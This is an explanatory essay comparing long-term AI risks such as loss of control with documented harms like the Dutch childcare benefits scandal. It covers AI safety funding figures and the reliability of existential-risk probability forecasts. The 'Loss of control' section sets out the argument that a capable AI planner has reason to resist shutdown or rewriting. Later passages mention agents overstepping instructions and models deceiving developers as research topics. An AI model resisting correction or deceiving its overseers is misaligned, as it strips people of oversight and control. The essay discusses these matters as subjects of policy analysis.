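# Why long-term AI risks are hard to fund and prioritise against present-day harms

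## What separates a long-term AI risk from a documented harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do damage, and some researchers fear that much more capable systems could do far worse. People who set laws, funding and research priorities have to weigh one against the other. A *documented harm* is damage that a deployed AI system has already caused and that investigators can trace to people, dates and costs, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match or a benefit that an agency withdrew because of a faulty risk score. A *long-term risk* is possible severe damage from systems more capable or more widely used than today's, and knowledge of it comes mainly from argument, forecasts and experiments. The usual example is loss of human control over a very capable system. Institutions tend to find long-term risks harder to rank and fund, but there are large exceptions. By 2026 a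 few wealthy donors were spending heavily on long-term risks, while many general foundations preferred to support work on AI's present effects.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*. The office's profiling treated dual nationality and foreign origin as signs of possible fraud. Many of the families lost their homes or jobs. Officials and strict repayment rules caused much of the harm alongside the software, so the sums that follow cover the whole scandal, not just the algorithm's share.

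Some 69,000 people applied for redress. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of official answers to the lower house of parliament. (This figure counts successful claimants, so it is not comparable with the 26,000 accused families.) Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. Compensation under the two main schemes had passed €1.7 billion, and the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion of its €11.3 billion budget.

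Even here the count is in dispute. The first check rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims. However, NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, based on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos. These sources put the number of compensated parents who were not really victims at 20,000 or more, which would be close to half of the official total.

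Tracing each loss to its cause is also slow. About 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that assesses actual damage, and at its pace it would have needed another 15 years to clear the queue, according to the Dutch central government's notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government therefore asked them to choose a quicker route based on standard amounts. Parents can still ask for an individual calculation afterwards, but they may receive less because assessors then examine causation more closely. The government wants to finish paying by the end of 2027 but will probably miss that deadline, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*.

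There is no serious doubt that the State has to pay, but the limits of that duty are still being settled. On 25 November 2026 the district court in The Hague held the State liable to the children of one mother affected by the benefits scandal. Eight days later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026). *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, from the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, gives the fullest account. The benefit rules protect the parent who applies and not the children, but the court found that the State could have foreseen the harm to the whole family and had given the children's interests too little weight. The ruling does not automatically extend to other children, who would each have to show that the State was careless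 towards them in particular and which of their problems the scandal caused.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that is acting against their interests. The worry starts from the control problem, which is the difficulty of getting a system to do what people want. This is hard partly because nobody can specify "what we want" in enough detail to cover every situation, as Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) explain in the glossary of *Views on AI aren't binary*. A system with a slightly wrong goal is only a nuisance while it has little power. But a system that plans over long periods will usually do worse at its goal, whatever the goal is, if someone shuts it down or rewrites it, so a sufficiently capable planner has a reason to prevent both. Critics dispute every step of this argument. Nobody has yet fully lost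 control of a system, and tests or incidents in which AI agents overstep their instructions are evidence about the risk, not instances of it.

In the Dutch case, we can say who was harmed and when, what the evidence is, who was at fault and what the remedy is. For loss of control, most of those answers are missing. It could hurt everyone alive and, if it led to extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects (the outcomes that define an *existential risk*), everyone who might have lived later. No one can say when it would happen. Any probability someone gives is a *subjective probability*, which measures how strongly that person believes it will happen and isn't based on a frequency or a tested model. Responsibility is spread across competing developers, their suppliers and several governments, and probably none of them could prevent the outcome alone.

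The two cases differ most in whether victims can be compensated. The Dutch State did pay, though late and clumsily. After a severe loss of control, there may be no treasury to pay compensation, no court to order it and no one left to claim it, so the money has to be spent on precautions beforehand. If those precautions work, no one can identify a person they saved.

Documented harms and long-term risks also differ in how disputes about them can be resolved. A Dutch parent rejected by an assessor can object and then appeal, and someone will decide the case from the file. Researchers who disagree about loss of control have no such procedure. According to Bristow and colleagues, some think people will eventually build autonomous agents that nobody can control if development continues, while others put the probability at negligible or zero for the foreseeable future.

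### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

It would be natural to say that time separates the two cases. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how writers on AI use the labels and found that they mix several measures, sometimes within one definition. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, had defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", which is about timing, and long-term issues as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced, which is about technology. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions, each of them a sliding scale. Applied to the two cases, they come out roughly like this:

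| Dimension | What varies | Dutch benefits scandal | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced the AI system is | Risk profiling | Systems well beyond today's |
| Impacts | How far ahead the effects fall | Immediate, with claims still open in 2026 | No date; effects possibly permanent |
| Certainty | How well people understand the issue | Established, with a disputed count | Disputed at every step |
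| Extremity | How large the damage is | Tens of thousands of families | Up to everyone |

The cases sit near opposite ends of all four scales, so they illustrate the differences well but can't show which difference matters to a funder. A funder who prefers problems like the Dutch one may care about certainty, feel a special duty to people already alive, or want to help whoever is worst off. The reason matters because better evidence about loss of control ought to influence a funder who cares about certainty, but may not change the others' minds.

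Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that much of the disagreement comes from a tension between prioritising impacts that are more certain and those that are more extreme. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he thought nobody could work productively on so remote a problem. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, was by contrast interested in advanced AI because, other things equal, it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people, and more deeply.

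Loose labels also lead people to answer arguments that no one made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to be working on the problem already.

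The terms have also aged badly. If long-term risks are those from systems "more capable than today's", each new generation of systems moves some risks out of that category, even though the harm in question stays the same. Bristow and colleagues object to both "near-term" and "long-term". They argue that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, so they are hardly "near-term", and that failures of control may do significant damage within a decade, if they have not begun to already.

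### Diffuse and accumulating harm

The four scales leave out diffuseness, which matters a good deal to institutions. A risk is *diffuse* when it has no identified victim, no date and no single party responsible for preventing it. Loss of control is diffuse, but so are many ordinary present-day harms. Suppose a hiring tool lowers the chance of an interview by one percentage point for applicants from a certain group, and five million of them apply through it. Fifty thousand people miss an interview as a result, but none of them can tell that they were affected. The harm has no clear date, and the employer, the vendor and the supplier of the training data can each blame the other two.

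But a grave danger can be quite specific. If a developer's own tests show that its next model gives usable help with a biological weapon, the company, the planned release and an obvious precaution can all be identified, although the possible victims are still unknown. Bristow and colleagues list how current systems affect the risk of bioterrorism among the contested questions that researchers can test empirically.

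The Dutch scandal probably looked diffuse for years. A family that received a demand for repayment in 2012 had little way of knowing that thousands of others had received one too. These scattered losses became a documented harm only through registration, case files and court rulings. Whether a harm counts as documented depends partly on how thoroughly people have investigated it.

Some harms fall between the two types because they build up over time. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and whether data-hungry applications are already shifting norms of privacy. In both examples, the technology already exists but the consequence is remote. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh applies similar reasoning to existential risk. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system,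 with an "accumulative" one. In the latter, smaller disruptions such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability interact and weaken a society's institutions until the society collapses under a shock it would once have survived.

Researchers can document many of those disruptions one at a time. Predictions about whether they would compound, or whether societies would recover between them, are about as hard to check as predictions about loss of control. If Kasirzadeh is right, though, a foundation that funds work on surveillance may be reducing an existential risk even if it doesn't describe its grants that way.

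### Whether there are two camps

Public debate tends to divide people into those who care about present harms and those who care about distant ones. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter put speculative risks ahead of harms that the industry was already causing. Their objection is close to the *distraction claim*, the idea that attention to long-term risk takes attention, law-making or money away from documented harms.

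Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a caricature. Security specialists, open-source developers, regulators and people outside rich countries fit neither stereotype. People within each supposed camp disagree about whether intelligence can be quantified and whether openly released models are dangerous. Both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies.

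Still, Bristow and colleagues accept more of the division than their title suggests. They trace it partly to disagreement over how likely uncontrollable agents are, and partly to a difference in values between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and first helping those who carry the heaviest burdens now. They know of no comprehensive map of opinion, so they cannot say how many researchers hold mixed positions. On this evidence, the labels are better suited to classifying reasons than people.

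### Weighing and paying

*Expected value*, the usual tool for comparing such unlike harms, is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths has an expected loss of a thousand lives, the same as a thousand certain deaths. People often take the probability from a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which they estimate how frequent a future event will be. An insurer, for example, prices fire cover from how often similar houses have burned. There is no agreed reference class for loss of control over AI.

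The *cost of concern* is the money, attention, credibility and competitive position that acting on a worry uses up, along with the benefits it delays. For example, a hospital that holds back an AI scan reader for another year of testing misses tumours that the software would have caught.

Which funders can support work on long-term AI risks, and on what grounds, depends on whose money they are spending. Private donors who spend their own fortunes can act on an expected-value argument even if it persuades nobody else. General foundations answer to trustees and usually want to show whom a grant has helped. Governments answer to voters and to courts, and most people who bring claims in court have already been harmed. AI companies pay for safety research on their own systems, and they have a commercial interest in the subject because, as Bristow and colleagues point out, talk of existential risk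 makes a company's technology sound powerful.

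## Which kind of AI risk gets the money?

By 2026, private donors were giving far more to work on long-term AI risks than a prominent coalition of general foundations had pledged to address AI's effects on society. The gap is large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a good deal. But most of the long-term money comes from a few very rich people, and figures from donors leave out most of what governments and companies spend on either kind of risk.

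### The funders of AI safety

Donors usually file work on long-term risk under "AI safety". The label covers research on keeping advanced systems under human control, policy work on the companies that build them, and training for people who want to do either. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main grant-makers gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. (Manifund is a small funder itself and runs a public platform for grants.) Its figures as of 1 November 2026 were:

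| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409M | $1B | Its own statements |
| OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI | $0 | $250M | Estimate from grants in preparation in June |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60M | $200M | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30M | $100M | Upper limit of its plan for all its causes |
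| Astralis Foundation, a European pooled fund | Not given | $100M | Year-end goal in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main grant round, now decided |
| Lightcone Commons, a new joint grant round | $0 | $45M | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15M | $40M | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Manifund's estimate |
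| Four smaller funders together | About $7M | About $33M | Mostly extrapolation |

The rows add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but Manifund warns that many entries are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because one funder gives through another. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes grants itself.

Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. It spent roughly $46 million on AI safety in 2023, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, according to a commonly quoted estimate. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety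 research, security, and recruiting and training researchers. It was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026 and had committed $352 million in August alone.

These numbers don't quite match the table. Manifund added up two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists to get $409 million for 2025, and one of those lists, judging by its name, covers global catastrophic risks in general. Manifund also describes the $1 billion for 2026 as money for "catastrophic risks", but Coefficient counts its biosecurity grants separately, at more than $150 million so far that year, so the billion appears to be for AI alone.

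Outsiders can't yet check the billion against a list of grants. By the autumn, Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million for 2026, but they left out its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million for a new research organisation, Resolution, and more than $70 million for Redwood Research. The Redwood money is meant to last two years, so some of what Coefficient commits in 2026 will pay for work in 2027 and later.

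The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is much less certain. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by 1 November it had not published a list of recipients. The programme covers the safety of AI models, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money will go to long-term risk even if the foundation spends the full amount.

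### Humanity AI

In October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, announced a five-year, $500 million initiative called Humanity AI. According to the MacArthur Foundation, its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and the economy, and security. MacArthur uses "security" differently from Coefficient. MacArthur's examples are driverless cars and automated credit and lending decisions, where the systems are already in use and a wrong decision has an identifiable victim.

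Some of this rests on forecasts, such as whether AI will replace a particular group of workers, rather than on documented harm. Still, it concerns identifiable people and systems that already exist or soon will, and a foundation can visit the schools and workplaces it wants to protect.

Spread evenly, $500 million over five years is $100 million a year, a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. Each foundation makes its own grants in line with the shared priorities, and Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a non-profit that manages money for donors, runs a pooled fund alongside them.

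The pooled fund has started slowly. Its first announcement, Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), came in May and covered $8 million in awards and $10 million set aside for a later open call. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the recipients, most of which study or contest the effects of existing systems. Ten groups received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for policy work on AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice, for work on accountability and repair after digital and AI harms. The other $3 million in awards pays for AI Civics, which will bring people together in public libraries to discuss how their communities should use and govern AI.

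The open call for community-led projects on education, work and the arts ran from 10 September to 21 October 2026, according to Humanity AI (2026). A year after its launch, the coalition had announced only $8 million in pooled grants, less than Coefficient committed on an average day in August 2026. That comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out what the ten foundations gave separately.

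Some large AI pledges are meant to spread AI's benefits, not to address long-term risks or present-day harms. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* mentions another coalition, including the Gates Foundation and the Ballmer Group, that will spend $1 billion over 15 years on AI tools for public defenders, parole officers and social workers. Much of the giving by people who made fortunes in technology is similar, according to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026). For example, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund disease research that uses AI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to scientists. A large total for "AI philanthropy" can therefore include little money for either kind of risk.

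### Public research money

Governments also fund work on long-term risk, but the grant programmes with published figures are small compared with Coefficient's funding. The UK's main programme is the Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that runs it, the project began in July 2025 with over £15 million and offers individual grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 its total funding had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first round supported about 60 projects in eight countries.

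The backers of the £27 million include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. They also include Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which already have rows in the table, so adding the £27 million to the table's total would count some donations twice.

DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) and the National Science Foundation developed the American programme, AI Forge, with help from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It pays universities to work on interpretability (finding out how a model arrives at its outputs), control (keeping a system within limits even if it behaves badly) and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to its first request for information.

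AI Forge's awards are modest. A DARPA document describes projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more that last up to a year, and DARPA expects to make several awards. The first cycle capped projects at $1.5 million each, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website. In August 2026 that page listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Ten awards at the cap would cost $15 million, about a tenth of Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

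The UK and US governments both justify funding this research without relying on an argument about human extinction. The UK government warns that powerful models could become hard to control, but it also says that alignment research will build public trust and help people adopt systems that raise productivity and shorten medical scans. DARPA (2026) describes its research as "unique to national security needs". Interpretability research can help both a general who wants a reliable system this year and a researcher who worries about loss of control in ten years. Governments can fund it more easily because it has both uses, but this also makes it harder to tell how much of the budget is for long-term risk.

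### What the totals leave out

Philanthropy is only a small part of what people spend on harms that have already happened, so these figures don't show that society spends ten times as much on long-term risk as on present harm. Data-protection authorities investigate unlawful profiling, equality bodies and courts hear discrimination cases, and large companies employ trust-and-safety teams to deal with abuse of their products. Humanity AI's $500 million includes none of this spending.

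The €6.9 billion bill for redress in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal is more than three times the total of the 2026 column in Manifund's table, although it built up over several years and includes compensation for harm the algorithm did not cause. Compensation for past victims is also weak evidence of how much a government will spend to prevent the next case, and someone who works on preventing algorithmic discrimination could reasonably reply that none of this money helped their work.

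The figures for long-term risk also have a large gap. Manifund counts grant-makers, so it leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers and the computing power they use. Some of that work deals with loss of control, and some stops today's chatbots from giving dangerous or offensive answers. The same researchers may do both in one week, so even a company that wanted to publish the split would struggle to work it out. The bulletin also leaves out gifts in kind, such as Nvidia's promise in October 2026 of computing capacity "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents.

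The figures differ in kind as well as coverage. Humanity AI's is a five-year pledge, Coefficient's is a year's commitments, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's is a set of recommendations that its donors mostly follow. Manifund cites a September 2026 press report that the OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes but had paid out less than $200 million. The foundation's giving therefore looks almost four times as large when measured by approvals rather than payments.

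The figures support a narrower claim. Long-term AI risk is not short of private donations compared with present-day effects, and by 2026 it probably received much more. It is no longer true that nobody will fund it. The list of donors is more informative than the totals about whether most institutions find it hard to fund.

### Who gives to what

Four of the six largest funders in Manifund's table date from 2019 or earlier, so they were committed to the subject before ChatGPT made AI a mainstream concern. Their money comes from people willing to act on an expected-value argument. The Survival and Flourishing Fund began as a way to distribute money from one such donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He wants measures including speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

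The rows make this group look larger than it is. Moskovitz funds most of Coefficient's giving, and he also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026. Tallinn provided the rest. Both men are also funding Lightcone Commons, whose launch announcement listed $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz. Coefficient's share of the total falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026, but the fall would be smaller if giving were counted by donor instead of by organisation.

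The ten foundations behind Humanity AI, by contrast, have long-standing programmes on the arts, work, education and democracy, which they have extended to cover AI. A foundation that already supports trade unions can pay for a study of automated scheduling as part of that work. To fund research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, it would have to change its mission and learn a new way to weigh evidence.

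A few funders support work on both long-term AI risks and present-day harms. The OpenAI Foundation has committed an initial $250 million to help workers and economies adjust to AI, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. (This is separate from the $250 million in the table, which is Manifund's estimate for AI safety.) The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 local non-profits, many of them arts, news and support organisations. Both sums are part of a wider plan. In March, the foundation promised to give $1 billion within a year to causes including health research, jobs and children's mental health, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

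The OpenAI Foundation is an awkward example of a funder persuaded to prioritise long-term risk, because its wealth is largely a stake in the company whose technology creates much of the concern. OpenAI valued that stake at $130 billion in 2025. A nine-figure programme on loss of control from a general foundation with no connection to the AI industry would be much stronger evidence that the argument had persuaded other funders, but the table doesn't contain one.

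### What concentration does to a field

When one donor supplies most of a field's money, its mistakes affect the whole field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act when progress in AI made technical safety research more productive, and that it had to catch up later. In the meantime, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for some of that work. Without a second funder, good proposals would have had no other source of money.

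A dominant donor also limits what its grantees can do, especially in politics, where some groups need independent funding no matter how much that donor can give. A conservative think-tank that argues for AI regulation is more persuasive to conservatives if its money comes from other conservatives, and a group that works on European law benefits from European donors. According to Coefficient Giving, some conservative groups that might do useful work are not a good fit for Good Ventures.

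Many recipients therefore try to keep any single donor's share below half. Suppose a group takes no more than half of its budget from Good Ventures and has already reached that limit. If another donor gives it $1 million, it can accept a further $1 million from Good Ventures, so the outside gift can add $2 million to its budget. But when outside donors are scarce, a group may be unable to grow even if its main donor is willing to give more. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post, Muehlhauser, one of Coefficient's team leaders, concedes that other donors' money is scarcer than Coefficient's own, though the main shortage he describes is of staff to assess grants.

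A group's funders may be connected to each other, so their number can overstate its independence. The research organisation FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) presents its range of funders as protection against changes in the funding environment. The main funders were Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an industry-backed AI Safety Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Coefficient has also funded the Georgetown centre, so these five sources of money are not all unconnected. FAR.AI is still better protected than a group with one funder.

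The worst case is that a large donor disappears, which has happened to the field once. In February 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund to improve humanity's long-term prospects, with AI safety as one of its priorities. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, and had committed roughly $130 million by the end of June. In November customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX went bankrupt. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promises.

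Researchers who had left jobs or hired staff relying on a grant suddenly had to look for new donors at the same time, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research. Money they had already received wasn't entirely safe either. In 2023 the managers who took over FTX asked a court for records of about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had received from entities linked to FTX. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud that November, so recipients also had to explain their connection with him.

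Even an honest donor can leave a field in trouble by changing its mind or losing money when share prices fall. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived and that the plan is no longer on the fund's website. How much the OpenAI Foundation can give depends heavily on the value of a single company. General foundations have lean years too, but Humanity AI has ten of them, so it relies less on any one.

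Some newer funders slightly reduce the field's dependence on any one donor. Astralis says it pools money from well over a dozen donors in several countries, none of them dominant. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million in September 2026, to be spent over three to seven years. These sums would have transformed the field's funding in 2023, but they make little difference next to Coefficient's billion.

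### Too little or too much?

In a post, Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is still "profoundly underfunded". It mainly compares the field with climate change, which received about $9–15 billion from philanthropists in 2023, roughly 20 times Coefficient's estimate for AI safety and security in 2024. It also claims that it can usually find outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last grants Good Ventures would make. The post doesn't show how Coefficient arrived at that range, and Coefficient has an interest in attracting donors because it advises them.

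The climate comparison has weakened since then. A twentieth of climate philanthropy's $9–15 billion is $450–750 million. If the 2026 total for AI safety is near $1.85 billion, the old climate figure is only about five to eight times as large. More importantly, the comparison can't show how much AI safety *ought* to receive. Climate philanthropy might also be too small, or AI safety might have run out of good projects at a much lower sum. Muehlhauser's account suggests that the second possibility is plausible. He describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with too few people to find projects for them. Coefficient's argument that the field needs independent donors with their own judgement is stronger than its argument that the field is short of money.

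AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, takes the opposite view. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp complain that the schools of thought behind long-term AI safety receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. They cite OpenAI's grants for research on superhuman systems, the UK's Alignment Project and $336 million from Open Philanthropy. The $336 million figure comes from a 2023 overview, and Coefficient committed more than that in August 2026 alone.

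Events have strengthened Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about the size of the private money. But "outsized" implies a comparison, and they don't give a figure for accountability work, regulators or courts. Their explanation for the money is only partly convincing. OpenAI does pay for alignment research, and the OpenAI Foundation is now one of the field's largest funders. But Tallinn's speed limits and liability laws would be expensive for AI companies. Coefficient and Good Ventures say that by default they donate any shares they acquire in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the policies they fund.

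Both complaints about money could be true. Research on loss of control could be underfunded for the size of the danger while groups that help the victims of a faulty benefits system struggle to pay their staff. Coefficient and AlgorithmWatch disagree instead about how to judge the size of the danger. Coefficient relies partly on surveys in which experts estimate the probability of a catastrophe, while Müller and Spielkamp regard such numbers as false precision.

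## Can anyone put a defensible probability on a long-term AI risk?

Müller and Spielkamp direct their charge of false precision at numbers such as *p(doom)*, a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something close to it. People who quote these numbers often distrust them too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", as Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)*.

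Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most detailed version of the charge in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments using such forecasts, but not to academics, companies or other private decision-makers doing so. Unlike someone betting on a horse, a government that limits what people may do owes them reasons, and if it acts on a forecast, the forecaster has to supply those reasons. If a government stopped developers from releasing open models, which anyone can download and alter, the developers and users who lose out could fairly ask where the probability came from.

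### Frequencies, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by counting how often similar things have happened, by deriving the probability from a model they both trust, or by asking the sceptic to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

Estimating a probability by counting past events depends on which events are counted, known as the reference class. In car insurance, choosing a different set of past accidents might change the estimate by 20%. The choice is harder for political events. In 2015, no country had ever left the euro, so someone forecasting a Greek exit had to decide whether it most resembled a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced change of currency. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for human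 extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

A model can sometimes make up for missing observations, as it does for asteroids. No one has observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have recorded thousands of small ones. They know how the frequency of impacts changes with their energy, so they can extrapolate to much larger ones. They then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some assumptions about physics to estimate the energy at which an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together, these steps give a probability that a sceptic can check.

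Even for asteroids, this covers only the physical part of the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal points out that nobody has comparable data on whether people would manage to deflect the asteroid. He also gives an example of extrapolating too far from good data. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls followed a regular curve. Extended to the whole human population, the curve gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this number seriously. The data cover three powers of ten and the extrapolation another seven, so a slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

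Too few deaths from AI have been recorded to draw even a curve like that one, and those deaths involved systems unlike the ones people fear. Some researchers have tried to model when very capable AI might arrive by assuming that it will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, their models don't estimate whether people could control it.

The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's own judgement. Forecasters can argue that their reasoning is hard to put into words but that their past successes make it worth trusting. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that intuition also has to draw on past cases or on some idea of how the world works, and that there is little of either for long-term AI risks. As evidence, they point to the wide variation in forecasters' estimates.

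### The 2022 tournament

The largest set of such judgements at the time came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute recruited 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants answered questions about risks up to 2100 as well as many shorter-term ones. They wrote down their reasons, read other people's and tried to change each other's minds.

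Forecasts made in 2022 about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay forecasters for being right. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore gave bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, according to its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The idea is that people who expect others to think hard will do best by thinking hard themselves.

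The median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates varied more within each group than between the two medians. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, the upper quartile was 1%, and the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the published graph. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

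Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. The peer-reviewed paper *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) says this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since events would not prove them wrong for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

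Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the institute's announcement. They had argued in written threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous team members, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies. But the institute later brought sceptics and worried forecasters together for a longer exchange, and the main disagreement remained. Many of their differences were about how the world works in general. The two sides were much closer on a vaguer question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. Sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and worried participants 40%.

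The wording of a question can matter more than who answers it. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. It then asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples of unlikely events such as death by lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples probably lowered the answers, but a percentage scale may raise them, because people rarely use it for anything below 1%. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for tournament participants, who either had settled views or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still be larger than the gap between the two groups' medians.

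### Why a good track record doesn't help much

People who disagree about the risk could perhaps still identify good forecasters and listen to them. This works for elections, but skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a mathematical problem, which is that forecasters can enormously exaggerate rare risks without hurting their scores.

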